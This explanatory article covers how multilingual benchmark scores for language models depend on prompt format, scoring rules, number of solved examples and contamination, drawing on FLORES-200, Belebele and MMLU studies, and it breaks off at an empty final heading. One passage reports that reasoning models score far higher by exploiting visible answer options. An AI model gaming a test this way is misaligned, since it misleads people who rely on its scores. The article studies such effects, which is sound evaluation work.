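# Benchmark contamination and the reliability of few-shot evaluation of large language models across many languages

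## What a benchmark score in one language is made of

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of test items with known answers. Researchers run a model on every item, compare its outputs with the answers and report one number, which other people read as a measure of what the model can do. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text, and English dominates most of those collections. Researchers therefore use multilingual benchmarks to measure how well a given model works in languages such as Tamil, Yoruba or Khmer. The scores are hard to interpret because they depend on more than the model's ability in the language. They also depend on the wording of the question, the number of solved examples that come before it, which items are in the test, and whether the model met those items during training, a problem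 researchers call contamination.

Most tests that cover many languages are parallel benchmarks, in which human or machine translators put one set of items into every other language. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 multilingual benchmarks and found that 56% of all pairings of a dataset with a language rely on translation from English. Because the content is meant to stay the same, a gap between scores in two languages should reflect the model rather than the questions. Much of the evidence on how far this is true comes from three parallel benchmarks: FLORES-200, Belebele and the translated versions of MMLU.

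### Three tests

FLORES-200 is a machine translation benchmark that a team at Meta published in 2022. Its English sentences come from Wikinews, Wikijunior (a collection of children's books) and the travel guide Wikivoyage. Experienced translators who are native speakers of the target languages translated them into about 200 languages. The benchmark has 3,001 sentences in three splits: 997 for development, 1,012 for public testing, and 992 that the team withholds. Because every sentence exists in every language, any language can be the source and any other the target. Each ordered pair of languages is a separate translation direction, so English to Tamil and Tamil to English count as two, and 200 languages yield almost 40,000.

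Belebele is a reading comprehension test built from FLORES-200. Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *The BELEBELE Benchmark*, grouped FLORES-200 sentences into 488 short passages and had annotators write 900 questions about them in English, each with four options and one right answer. Every question has to be answerable from the passage alone. To catch giveaways, the team trained a simple classifier that used only the words in the text, not their order. It reached 28% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Human translators then put the questions and answers into other languages, for a total of 122 language variants. Some languages count twice, such as Hindi, which appears in its own script and in Latin letters.

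Belebele and the public part of FLORES-200 share nearly all their text. Belebele's passages average 4.1 sentences each, or about 2,000 sentences in total, and the two public splits of FLORES-200 contain 2,009. None of the passages comes from the withheld split. A model trained on the public FLORES sentences has therefore also been trained on Belebele's passages, though not on its questions.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues assembled MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) in English in 2020 from exam material in 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, computer science and law. It has about 14,000 four-option questions and no passages, so a model must already know the material. Several translated versions exist, many of them machine-translated. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) is a more careful version that covers 42 languages: English, 14 with professional translation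 and correction, 11 translated by volunteers and other crowd contributors, and 16 translated by machine. The quality of the text therefore varies by language, and many questions assume knowledge of the United States.

### One Belebele question, from file to score

One Belebele passage is about insects, which were the first animals to fly. Flight helped them escape enemies and find food and mates. Most insects can also fold their wings back along the body, which gives them more small places to hide. The question is what wing folding increases, and the options are food supply, hiding spaces, finding mates and flight speed. The correct answer is hiding spaces, the only option connected to folding. Food, mates and flight also appear in the passage, so a reader who merely matches words can pick any of the three wrong answers.

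In the test file, this question takes up one row per language variant, 122 of the 109,800 rows. A program turns each row into a prompt, the text that the model receives. For models without chat training, Bandarkar and colleagues used a bare layout: the passage, the question, four options labeled A to D, and the word "Answer" followed by a colon. Above it they placed five solved items in the same layout, with the correct letter filled in. Each solved item is a shot, so this test is five-shot, and a prompt without any is zero-shot. The shots show the model what kind of reply should come next, without changing its internal parameters. Belebele has no training questions, so the team drew the shots from a pool of 67,500 questions from older English datasets. A model tested in Tigrinya therefore receives five solved items in English and then an unsolved one in Tigrinya. Everything else about the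 prompt (instructions and their language, option labels, layout) is the prompt format.

The model then outputs a list of probabilities, one for each word or fragment of a word that could come next. Suppose it puts 20% on A, 31% on B, 5% on C and 12% on D, and spreads the remaining 32% over everything else. The scoring program compares only the four letters, picks B, and records a 1 because B, "hiding spaces", is the correct answer. A model that put 99% on B would also get a 1.

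This rule for marking answers right or wrong is called answer scoring. In another common version, the model writes a reply and a program searches it for a letter. Bandarkar and colleagues used that version for chat models, zero-shot, with instructions in English, and accepted "(A)" as well as "A". The choice of version affects the lowest scores. Comparing four probabilities always yields a letter, so a model that understands nothing still gets about 25%, whereas a written reply may contain no usable letter, so a model can score well below the guessing rate.

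The program counts the correct answers and divides by 900, so a single question moves the score by 0.11 percentage points. In the five-shot setting, the team did this three times and averaged the runs. Scores are then usually averaged over languages, which hides much of the variation between them. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, a leading open model of 2023, scored 90.9% in English and averaged 48.0% over all 122 variants. It scored below 50% in about three-fifths of the variants and reached 70% in roughly a quarter. For comparison, four of the paper's authors each answered about 30 of the English questions and got 97.6% right.

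### One FLORES sentence and its BLEU score

The first sentence of the insect passage is also an item in FLORES-200: "Insects were the first animals to take to the air." The Portuguese reference is "Insetos foram os primeiros animais a irem para o ar." Translation has no single right answer, so the score has to measure how similar the output is to the reference. BLEU, the oldest score in common use, counts the single words and the runs of two, three and four words that the output shares with the reference.

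Take an invented output, "Insetos foram os primeiros animais a voar", which means that insects were the first animals to fly. With the full stop counted as a word, 7 of its 8 words occur in the reference, along with 5 of its 7 two-word runs, 4 of 6 three-word runs and 3 of 5 four-word runs. BLEU multiplies the four fractions and takes the fourth root:

(7/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 × 3/5)^(1/4) = 0.25^(1/4) ≈ 0.707

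The next step is a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference. This output has 8 words and the reference has 11, so the penalty is exp(1 − 11/8) ≈ 0.687. Multiplying by this penalty gives 0.486, which papers usually print as 48.6.

Another model might copy the reference but add one letter, writing "mar" instead of "ar", so that the insects go to the sea. Its fractions are 10/11, 8/10, 7/9 and 6/8, and there is no length penalty. This absurd translation scores 80.7, which is 32 points higher than the faithful one.

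Published BLEU scores are less affected by such accidents, because the program pools the counts from all sentences in a translation direction, usually the 1,012 of the public test split, before computing any fractions. Pooling does not remove the bias against good wording that differs from the reference. Uppadhyay and colleagues point out that such measures came from work centred on English and can be poor guides in languages where words take many endings or spelling is not fixed. For the same reason, a BLEU score of 30 does not mean the same quality for translation into Finnish as for translation into Portuguese.

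Two other scores, chrF++ and COMET, often appear beside it. chrF++ counts the runs of up to six characters, the single words and the word pairs that the output shares with the reference, so a word with the wrong ending still earns partial credit. This is fairer to languages with rich grammar, but it would make the slip from air to sea look even smaller. COMET is a model trained on human ratings of earlier translations. It takes the source sentence, the output and the reference, and estimates how close their meanings are. It should give the slip a lower score, at least in Portuguese, but its estimates are less trustworthy in languages with few or no such ratings.

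### What moves a score when ability stays the same

Four things can change the same model's score. The prompt format and the number of shots change the task, the sample of items adds chance error, and contamination makes the score an unreliable measure of ability.

Prompt format can have a large effect on the score. When Bandarkar and colleagues machine-translated the English instructions for the chat version of Llama 2 into the language of each test, leaving the passages and questions unchanged, its average on those languages fell from 44.9% to 38.7%. In around 25 languages, its score fell below chance. The effect of the number of shots is harder to isolate because other things tend to change with it. In English, the base Llama 2 scored 90.9% with five shots and the chat version scored 78.8% with none, but the two runs also differed in training, prompt format and answer scoring, so we can't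 tell how much of the 12-point gap came from the shots.

Belebele's 900 questions are a sample of the many that annotators could have written about such passages. A different 900 would have given a slightly higher or lower score, and this sampling error shrinks as the number of questions grows.

Contamination, also called test-set leakage, is the presence of a benchmark's test items, in original or altered form, in a model's training data. The altered forms include paraphrases and, importantly for parallel benchmarks, translations. A contaminated model may pick "hiding spaces" because it has seen the question with its answer, in which case its score is weak evidence of how well it would read a new passage. Unlike sampling error, contamination mostly raises scores, and a longer test does not reduce the distortion if the extra items leaked too. Contamination is also the hardest of the four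 to check from outside. A developer can publish the prompt and the number of shots, and anyone can work out the sampling error, but the clearest evidence of leakage is in the training data, which the makers of the leading models do not release.

Bandarkar and colleagues wrote that releasing Belebele openly might let its questions end up in future training data, but they decided that the benefits of release far outweighed the harm. FLORES-200 instead withholds 992 of its sentences, so outside researchers cannot simply download them and run their own tests.

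### What developers report in 2026

Developers often don't publish the information needed to assess these concerns. Uppadhyay and colleagues checked the technical reports, model cards and blog posts for 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026, 15 of them open-weight (anyone can download the model) and 8 closed. They looked for five things: the language mix of the training data, any multilingual test, the list of languages in that test, a named method for detecting contamination, and the results of a contamination check. The average release reported 1.87 of the five, with 2.47 for open-weight models and 0.75 for closed ones. About 35% reported no multilingual test, and 87% reported no contamination analysis. The three that did report one, Llama 3, Gemma and GPT-OSS, used techniques meant for English tests, which would not catch a question that leaked in translation. FLORES-200 was among the three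 most popular multilingual datasets, but it appeared in only 4 of the 23 reports.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is among the developers that publish a multilingual score. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, reports an average of 94.0% across the 42 languages of Global MMLU. The model's predecessor, Fable 5, averaged 93.6%, Claude Opus 5 averaged 92.5% and the smaller Sonnet 5 averaged 89.0%. On MILU, a test of knowledge in ten Indian languages and English, Fable 5.1 scored 93.0%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor on November 9.

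With six wrong answers in a hundred, there is little room for improvement. The highest achievable score must be somewhat below 100%, because a test of 14,000 questions contains some with a faulty answer key, and translation adds more errors. The scores of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 differ by 0.4 points, or about 56 questions per language on the full test, and each score comes from a single trial. In the card's multilingual section, Anthropic states that the models ran at maximum effort, without tools or a special system prompt. It does not give the wording of the questions or the number of shots there, and it describes no contamination check for either test.

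The card also gives one average rather than 42 scores. A single language at 80%, with the others near 94%, would lower that average by only a third of a point, which is less than the gap between the two Fable models. The card's description of the training process notes that the quality of Claude's output varies by language.

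## How the prompt format changed one model's MMLU score

In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard, which used MMLU as one of its four tests. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA, a leading open model at the time, scored much lower there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares the scores of eight models on the same MMLU questions, run with three different programs. The largest LLaMA, with 65 billion parameters, scored 63.6% with one program, 63.7% with another and 48.8% with the one the leaderboard used.

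### Three programs for one test

The Berkeley team that created MMLU wrote the program that Meta adapted for its paper. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) wrote another for HELM, its collection of benchmarks. The leaderboard used the Evaluation Harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit lab. All three programs put five solved examples before the question, list the options as A to D, and end the prompt with "Answer:". They differ in a few words of the prompt's layout and in how they score answers. The tokens in the table are the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes.

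| | Original (Berkeley) | HELM (Stanford) | Harness (EleutherAI, January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening line | Names the subject | Names the subject | None |
| Before the question | Nothing | "Question:" | "Question:" |
| Before the options | Nothing | Nothing | "Choices:" |
| What decides the answer | The most probable of the four letters | The most probable of all tokens | The most probable full option, letter and text together |
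| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

Bandarkar and colleagues used the Original rule for the five-shot Belebele test. HELM is stricter, because a model gets no credit if it ranks some other word above the right letter as the start of its reply. The Harness calculated the probability the model gave to each complete option, such as "C." followed by all the words of option C, and chose the most probable one.

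### One question, three marks

An invented question shows how the rules can give different results. It asks what causes the seasons on Earth, and the options are (A) sunspots, (B) distance from the Sun, (C) the tilt of Earth's axis and (D) ocean currents. The right answer is C. Suppose that after "Answer:" a model gives a probability of 27% to the letter C, 24% to B, 8% to A, 3% to D, 31% to the word "The" and 7% to everything else combined.

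The Original program compares the probabilities of only the four letters. C has the highest probability, so the program marks the model right. HELM marks it wrong because "The" is the most probable token overall, even though the model may have been about to write "The tilt of Earth's axis".

For the Harness we also need the probabilities of the words after the letter. Suppose the model gives 95% to each of the four words of option B once it has written "B", and 90% to each of the five words of option C once it has written "C". Treating each word as one token and ignoring punctuation, the program multiplies:

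B: 0.24 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.195

C: 0.27 × 0.90⁵ ≈ 0.159

Multiplying the token probabilities of each answer gives B the highest score, so the model is marked wrong. The correct answer, C, scores lower partly because it is longer, and each extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. Some evaluations correct for this by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities. With the letter counted as a token, B scores about 0.72 (the fifth root of 0.195) and C scores about 0.74 (the sixth root of 0.159), so the model is marked right. The model's probabilities were the same under all four scoring methods, but the first and last marked it right and the other two marked it wrong.

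### Where the 15 points went

Hugging Face calls the gap for LLaMA 65B a 30% difference, which is relative to the lower score and equals about 15 points. In the company's table, the scores from HELM and the Original program are within 2.4 points of each other for all eight models, although HELM's rule is stricter. This is probably because a model that has just seen five questions answered with a letter rarely starts its own answer with anything else. Nearly all of the loss therefore appeared in the Harness, which changed both the layout and the scoring rule, so the table cannot separate their effects. A bug may also have contributed. In *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a complaint thread on the leaderboard's site, a user blamed a tokenization problem in the leaderboard's version of the Harness and expected a later version to raise LLaMA models' scores by around 5 points on average.

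Some models scored higher with the Harness than with the Original program. GPT-NeoX gained 7 points, and the small Falcon 7B gained almost 10, rising from 25.4%, about the guessing rate, to 35.0%. This may be because weak models struggle to connect a letter with the text beside it, which matters less when the program also scores the text.

The ranking also changed, because strong models lost points and weak ones gained them. Falcon 40B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, came first under the Harness, 3.9 points ahead of LLaMA 65B. Under each of the other two programs it came third, behind LLaMA 65B and the smaller LLaMA 30B. A developer using MMLU scores to choose between Falcon and LLaMA in mid-2023 would have reached opposite conclusions depending on which program produced the scores.

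Hugging Face considered using whichever program gave the highest average, to bring out as much of each model's ability as possible. It named the Original program as the highest, although its own table shows a slightly higher average for HELM (42.6% against 42.3%). The company also worried that limiting the choice to four letters helps weak models too much. In the *MMLU blog post discussion* that followed, a reader defended HELM, arguing that a test is unrealistic if it credits a model with an answer the model would never give in a chat. Contributors settled on the Original program as the standard and changed the Harness to match it, and Hugging Face began running all the models again.

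Stanford CRFM complained in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) that model developers were still reporting MMLU scores with non-standard prompting, citing Google's announcement of Gemini Ultra as an example. CRFM responded by creating a leaderboard that uses the same simple prompt for every model, and it published all the raw prompts.

### When the model writes its answer

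All three programs rely on probabilities, but chatbot users read written replies. In *Beyond Probabilities*, Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024) tested how well probabilities predict those replies. They gave ten open models from 2023 the same questions zero-shot and scored each model by its most probable letter, its most probable full option, and the option it chose in a written reply. They reported accuracy and also agreement, which is the share of questions on which two methods select the same option.

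On MMLU, Mistral 7B scored 38.5% by letter, 52.8% by written answer and 59.7% by full option. LLaMA 2 13B scored 44.6%, 41.7% and 52.3%, which put it about 6 points ahead of Mistral by letter but about 11 points behind by written answer. Two methods can also give similar scores while selecting different options. The chat version of LLaMA 2 7B scored 41.3% by letter and 40.0% by written answer, but the two methods selected the same option on only 81.4% of the questions.

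Belebele results varied less with the evaluation method. The chat version of LLaMA 2 70B chose the same option by letter and in writing on 93.4% of the English questions, and Mistral 7B beat LLaMA 2 13B by all three methods. This fits the design of the test, where the passage contains the answer, so a model that understands the passage should usually choose the same option under each method.

Lyu and colleagues then ran Mistral 7B and LLaMA 2 7B on Belebele in Amharic, Chinese, Russian, Swahili and Arabic. In all five languages, accuracy and agreement were lower than in English, and the letter method matched the written replies better than the full-option method did. The paper shows these results in charts but doesn't list the numbers, so it is hard to tell whether the results were much worse in Amharic than in Chinese.

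The English results suggest that agreement falls because a model guesses when it does not know the answer, and its guesses differ between the two scoring methods. LLaMA 1 7B scored 32.3% on English Belebele when it answered in writing, and the overlap between its right answers by letter and in writing was only 25.8%. For the chat version of LLaMA 2 70B, the overlap was 97.3%. If the same holds across languages, the choice of scoring method matters most in the languages a model understands least.

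### Option labels and wording

A translated benchmark fixes the passage, question and options, but not the rest of the prompt. Bandarkar and colleagues labelled the passage "P", the question "Q" and the options A to D in every language. *Cross-Lingual Optimization for Language Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a Belebele prompt format with translated field names, such as "Hati", "Swali" and "Jibu" for passage, question and answer in Swahili. It labels the options A to D in Chinese, German, Indonesian, Swahili and Yoruba, but uses the native labels 가), 나), 다) and 라) in Korean.

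Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment*, removed the labels, field names and instructions from their Belebele prompts, leaving only line breaks. After a few solved examples, the model has to write out the text of the right option, and the scoring program reads just enough of the output to tell the four options apart. The team chose this design for its 44 languages because it was studying how closely models tie each language to English, and English words in the prompt could have biased the measurement. Translating the prompt into every language was not feasible. Papers report accuracy from both this set-up and the lettered prompt as "Belebele", but the two test different skills, since only the lettered prompt requires the model to match an option to a symbol.

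*FIN-bench-v2* (Kytöniemi, Piha and colleagues, 2025) varies the wording of prompts within a single language. Three people wrote prompts for its suite of Finnish tests, which includes Belebele. Each task has five prompts that list the answer options and five in the cloze format, which leaves the options out and scores each one on how well it completes the text. The prompts for a task have roughly the same meaning, so differences between their scores show how sensitive a model is to wording. The suite includes both formats because earlier work had found that instruction-tuned models do better when the prompt lists the options, while base models usually do better without them.

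### English instructions or the test language

When Bandarkar and colleagues translated only the instructions into the test language, the chat version of LLaMA 2 70B scored about 6 points lower on Belebele on average. However, its scores tended to rise in languages where they were already high, and the share of languages in which it reached 70% rose from 3.4% to 7.9%.

They also tested the reverse, keeping the instructions in English and machine-translating the passage, question and options into English. The average across 91 languages rose from 44.1% to 57.1%. The model did clearly better in 68 of them and clearly worse in only two, German and Italian.

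| Language | Item in the language | Item translated into English |
|---|---|---|
| German | 69.4% | 65.7% |
| Italian | 68.6% | 66.1% |
| Japanese | 56.6% | 54.8% |
| Swahili | 35.1% | 57.8% |
| Malayalam | 30.1% | 63.0% |
| Kannada | 21.9% | 62.0% |
| Yoruba | 30.1% | 37.7% |
| Nigerian Fulfulde | 29.8% | 29.4% |

The ranking of the languages changes along with their scores. Kannada has the lowest score of all 91 languages when the items are in Kannada, but it scores higher than Japanese when both are translated into English. The left column measures how well LLaMA 2 read each language, and the right column measures how well a translation system and LLaMA 2's English worked together. Yoruba and Fulfulde gained little or nothing, probably because the translation system was weak in them too.

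Belebele also suits this method unusually well because its passages and questions began as English text, so translating them into English takes them back towards the original. *CulturALL* (2026), a benchmark of tasks tied to local culture, gave the opposite result. Models answered 36.4% of its items correctly in English translation, about 8 percentage points less than in the original languages. The paper offers the hypothesis that translation loses some of the cultural context.

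Newer studies have found conflicting results on which instruction language works best. In *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025), which combined three models and three benchmarks, English system prompts (the standing instructions that come before a user's question) did slightly worse than prompts in the language of the question, and accuracy varied more across languages under English prompts. In *Tears or Cheers?* (2026), a benchmark of emotional reactions across cultures, English prompts did better for both models in the prompt-language test, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-VL 8B, and matching the prompt to the language of the data brought no reliable gain.

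The disagreement may come more from the models and the rest of the prompt than from the languages. *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) gave models pairs of social media posts and fact-checked claims. Gemma 3 12B did better in most set-ups when the instructions were in the language of the post, but not in the zero-shot set-up. The Qwen3 models benefited from such instructions only when the prompt also included solved examples. A single rule such as "always prompt in English" would therefore favor some models over others.

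### Are low-resource languages more sensitive?

Bandarkar and colleagues' results point that way, at least for a 2023 model trained mostly on English. Translating the items into English added more than 20 points in nearly all low-resource languages and almost nothing in French or Spanish. But models are also weakest in low-resource languages, and weak models are more sensitive to format in English too. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found on MMLU that sensitivity falls as models of the same series get larger, and that chat models are less sensitive than their base models. Sensitivity also drops sharply once the prompt includes one solved example. A model might be as sensitive to format in English as it is in Yoruba if it knew English as poorly.

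To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test the same models in many languages with several formats and scoring rules. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (October 2026) states that no earlier work had applied several evaluation methods across a diverse set of languages. It compares four methods in 101 languages, grouped into four tiers by how much text each language has, but it tests grammar rather than reading or knowledge. It also repeats a warning from earlier research that testing another language with English instructions mixes up knowledge of that language with the ability to follow the task. Research on judge models, which grade other models' outputs, has a similar gap. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) notes that a recent comparison of 13 judges under rephrased prompts used only English.

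### Do reasoning models still care?

Most of the evidence so far comes from models that answer immediately. Reasoning models, which now lead the rankings, work through a problem in writing before they answer, so which letter they would predict next hardly matters. One could reasonably object that the 2023 episode applies only to an older kind of model.

The objection has good support in English. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three prompts. The first simply asked for the answer, the second told the model to act as an expert instructor and follow a set method, and the third allowed only a letter as the reply. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. For both models, equivalence tests showed that scores differed by less than 2 points between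 prompts.

Two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored between 56% and 64%. Their scores did not differ significantly between prompts, but they never passed the equivalence test, so a difference of more than 2 points remains possible. Ku's result therefore covers only models that get nearly everything right, in their strongest language. Memorization may also explain part of the result, because a model that has memorized an answer will give it under any wording. Ku presents only a separate 77-question test, given after the models' training data ended, as free of contamination.

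Other studies of reasoning models changed more than the wording and found large effects. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the answer options before reasoning, and the gap was larger for reasoning models. The options let a model work backwards or rule out answers. But *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that open answers scored more than 3 points higher than multiple choice in 7 of 15 cases.

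Format can also create a gap between models that otherwise score about the same. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 89.3% and 88.7% on hard mathematics problems when they could reason freely, but their scores diverged sharply under constraints on the answer format.

The top scores on multilingual MMLU are now very close. Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 differ by 0.4 points on Global MMLU, a fifth of the 2-point margin in Ku's test. A prompt effect small enough to pass that test could still reverse their order, unless Anthropic used the same prompt for both.

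## How the number of solved examples changes scores on Belebele and FLORES-200

Belebele's files don't specify how many solved examples to put in the prompt, so two papers can report accuracy on the same 900 questions after running quite different tests. Bandarkar and colleagues gave base models five examples in English and chat models none. In their label-free prompts, Al Ali and colleagues (2026) used three examples in the language under test. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), which studies how to make a multilingual model forget particular content, used no examples and took the option label with the highest probability as the model's answer.

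| Protocol | Solved examples | Their language | Option labels | What counts as the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele paper, base models | 5 | English | A to D | Most probable letter |
| Belebele paper, chat models | 0 | – | A to D | Letter in the written reply |
| 44-language study, 2026 | 3 | Test language | None | Text of the option, written out |
| Forgetting study, 2026 | 0 | – | Yes | Most probable label |

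If one model scores 75% under the five-shot protocol and another scores 72% under the three-shot protocol, the 3-point gap could come from the models, the labels, the number of examples or the language of the examples. An average Belebele item has about 109 words in English (79 in the passage, 13 in the question and 17 in the four options), so three Swahili examples give the model roughly 330 words of Swahili, while five English examples give it none. The training pool is all English, so anyone who wants solved examples in Swahili has to translate some or take them from the 900 test questions.

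No fixed correction would convert scores without examples into scores with five. In Korean, the base version of Llama 2 70B scored 77.8% with five examples, and the chat version scored 56.3% with none. In Khmer, the base version scored 27.0% and the chat version 30.6%, both close to the 25% expected from guessing. Like the two models' English scores, these figures do not isolate the effect of the examples, but they are consistent with the idea that examples help a model show what it understands without teaching it Khmer.

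### Format, labels and task

A solved example can show a model the task, the reply format, the allowed answers, and how people write the test language. The task, format and allowed answers are the same in every language of a parallel benchmark, so a model can pick them up from English examples. Only text in the test language could help a model read that language better.

Zhang, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning*, tried to separate these effects. They tested five models (XGLM, Llama 2, its chat version, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) on nine datasets in 56 languages, with zero, two, four and eight examples. The examples were in the test language and the instructions in English. Examples helped on tasks where the model writes free text, such as question answering and translation. On classification tasks, where the model chooses from a fixed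 set of answers, the results were mixed, and the base models often did worse with examples than without. Where examples helped, two to four gave nearly all of the gain.

The team then replaced the answers in the examples with random ones. On five of the six classification tests, this lowered no model's score by more than 1.5 points. On XQuAD, where the model writes a short answer taken from a passage, Llama 2 lost about 27 points and its chat version about 6. GPT-4 fell from 73.2 to 63.6 under the original prompt, but when the team added instructions on how to present the answer, it scored 79.3 with correct answers in the examples and 79.8 with random ones. The examples apparently helped GPT-4 mainly by showing the form of the answer, which the added instructions also did.

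Belebele resembles the classification tests because every question has four options, so its examples probably matter most to base models, which may not otherwise continue the prompt with a letter. For a chat model, a clear instruction should have much the same effect. Zhang and colleagues caution that if GPT-4's training data included these datasets, the examples might only have helped it recognize a familiar task, and results on a new task could differ.

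### Eight sentence pairs for FLORES

In translation the model has to produce the target language, so the examples can have a larger effect. In *Multilingual Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested large language models on FLORES-101, the predecessor of FLORES-200, in 606 translation directions. To save money, they used only the first 100 test sentences of each direction. They left out BLOOMZ's scores because its training data included FLORES. Every prompt for a direction began with the same eight sentence pairs, picked at random from the development split.

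For a closer look they took one base model, XGLM with 7.5 billion parameters, and changed the content of the eight examples. These are its BLEU scores on the full test set:

| Eight examples in the prompt | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight different sentence pairs | 37.4 | 26.5 | 19.9 | 11.1 |
| The same pair repeated | 35.1 | 19.7 | 17.9 | 7.9 |
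| Single words with translations | 25.1 | 5.8 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Whole documents with translations | 8.0 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Sentences with the wrong translations | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

XGLM stopped translating when the example pairs were mismatched. When one pair was repeated eight times, it kept most of its score from German into English, which suggests that a good part of the benefit of the examples there came from learning what the task was. The instruction mattered surprisingly little. XGLM averaged 25.1 over six translation directions when the text between source and translation read "can be summarized as", the same as with an equals sign.

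The order of the examples also affected the score. Zhu and colleagues reversed some of the pairs, putting English-to-German examples in a prompt for German-to-English translation. With four of the eight reversed, the score hardly fell. With seven reversed, it was 14.6 if the one unreversed pair came last and 5.4 if it came first, so the examples nearest the test sentence had the most influence.

Examples from a different translation direction lowered XGLM's score from German to English but usually raised it from Chinese to English, where the model was weaker, even when neither language in the example matched the test. That gain is easier to explain if examples mainly show the model that the task is translation than if they mainly teach it vocabulary.

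BLEU rose quickly from one example to eight, then levelled off, and had usually fallen by the time the prompt held 32 examples. Choosing examples similar to the test sentence worked no better than choosing at random. Even an "oracle" that looked for examples close to the reference translation did not help.

Later studies also find an early rise. *Multilingual Machine Translation with Open Large Language Models at Practical Scale* (2025) covers 28 languages and reports that COMET on FLORES-200 climbs steeply from one example to five and then stays flat, except for Mistral 7B, whose multilingual ability is relatively weak. *A Komi-Yazva--Russian Parallel Corpus and Evaluation Protocol* (2026) compares zero, four and eight examples for Komi-Yazva, a small language of the Urals. Nearly all models improved most between zero and four. A search chose those examples to match the test sentence, so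 the result may not hold for random pairs.

### A thousand examples for Oro

Scores do not level off after a handful of examples in every language. In *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation*, Lu, Jhajj and colleagues (2026) tested ten very low-resource languages from FLORES+, the extended version of FLORES-200, including Oro and Efik from Nigeria, Quechua, and Ladin from the Alps. They put up to 1,000 sentence pairs in each prompt, chosen either at random or with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share. They applied BM25 to the English sentences, so each test sentence came with examples on similar subjects. The table gives chrF++ scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash translating from English.

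| Examples | Average, random | Average, BM25 | Oro, random | Mauritian Creole, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34.4 | 36.7 | 23.3 | 58.3 |
| 50 | 37.5 | 40.3 | 31.6 | 59.7 |
| 250 | 40.2 | 41.2 | 39.3 | 60.1 |
| 1,000 | 41.7 | 41.8 | 42.9 | 60.8 |

The average score rises by about 3 points for each tenfold increase in the number of examples. This may explain why earlier studies saw a plateau. At that rate, going from four examples to eight adds only about 1 point, which is easy to mistake for no gain. The effect also varies a great deal by language. The score for Mauritian Creole, which is close to French, barely changes, while the score for Oro nearly doubles.

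The effect of adding examples also depends on the model and the direction of translation. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B sometimes broke down at 500 or 1,000 examples, partly because the prompt no longer fit in their context windows. Translation into English improved much less, probably because the models already write English well and only need to understand the source sentence. Unlike Zhu and colleagues, Lu and colleagues found that similar examples worked better than random ones, at least up to a few hundred. The results may differ because Lu and colleagues used a newer model that could make better use of the examples and tested languages it had more to learn about.

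Part of the gain may be specific to FLORES. The examples came from the same benchmark as the test sentences, and when the team replaced them with Bible verses, scores levelled off or fell as the number of examples grew. Efik and Ibibio benefited more from the Bible verses than the other languages did. A model that picks up the spelling habits and set phrases of the FLORES translators will score higher on chrF++ without conveying the meaning any better. COMET might have helped to distinguish such gains from better translation, but it does not cover these languages.

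The study also compared adding examples to the prompt with fine-tuning, which changes the model's parameters through further training. Adding 25 similar examples raised Gemma 3 27B's score on Efik from 19.8 to 28.4, slightly more than fine-tuning on 1,012 sentence pairs, which raised it to 27.3 without any examples in the prompt.

*It's All About In-Context Learning! Teaching Extremely Low-Resource Languages to LLMs* (Li, Zhao and Scarton, 2025) examines how to improve classification in languages a model hardly knows. The study tested three small open models on 20 languages, mainly on SIB-200, where the model assigns a text to one of seven topics. In languages where the models scored below 30%, adding one similar sentence with its English translation, but without its topic, raised accuracy by more than 22 points on average, compared with under 7 points in the other languages. Adding a randomly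 chosen sentence often lowered accuracy.

The models more likely picked up the right topic from the English translation of a similar text than learned Santali or N'Ko from one sentence. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model breaks nearly every Santali character into raw bytes, so it has few meaningful units to learn from. Ordinary solved examples, with their labels, worked best in low-resource languages that the model could already handle to some extent. For Belebele, this suggests that three examples in the test language will help if the model can already partly handle that language and do little otherwise, because an unrelated passage gives no clue to the answer.

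### When more examples lower the score

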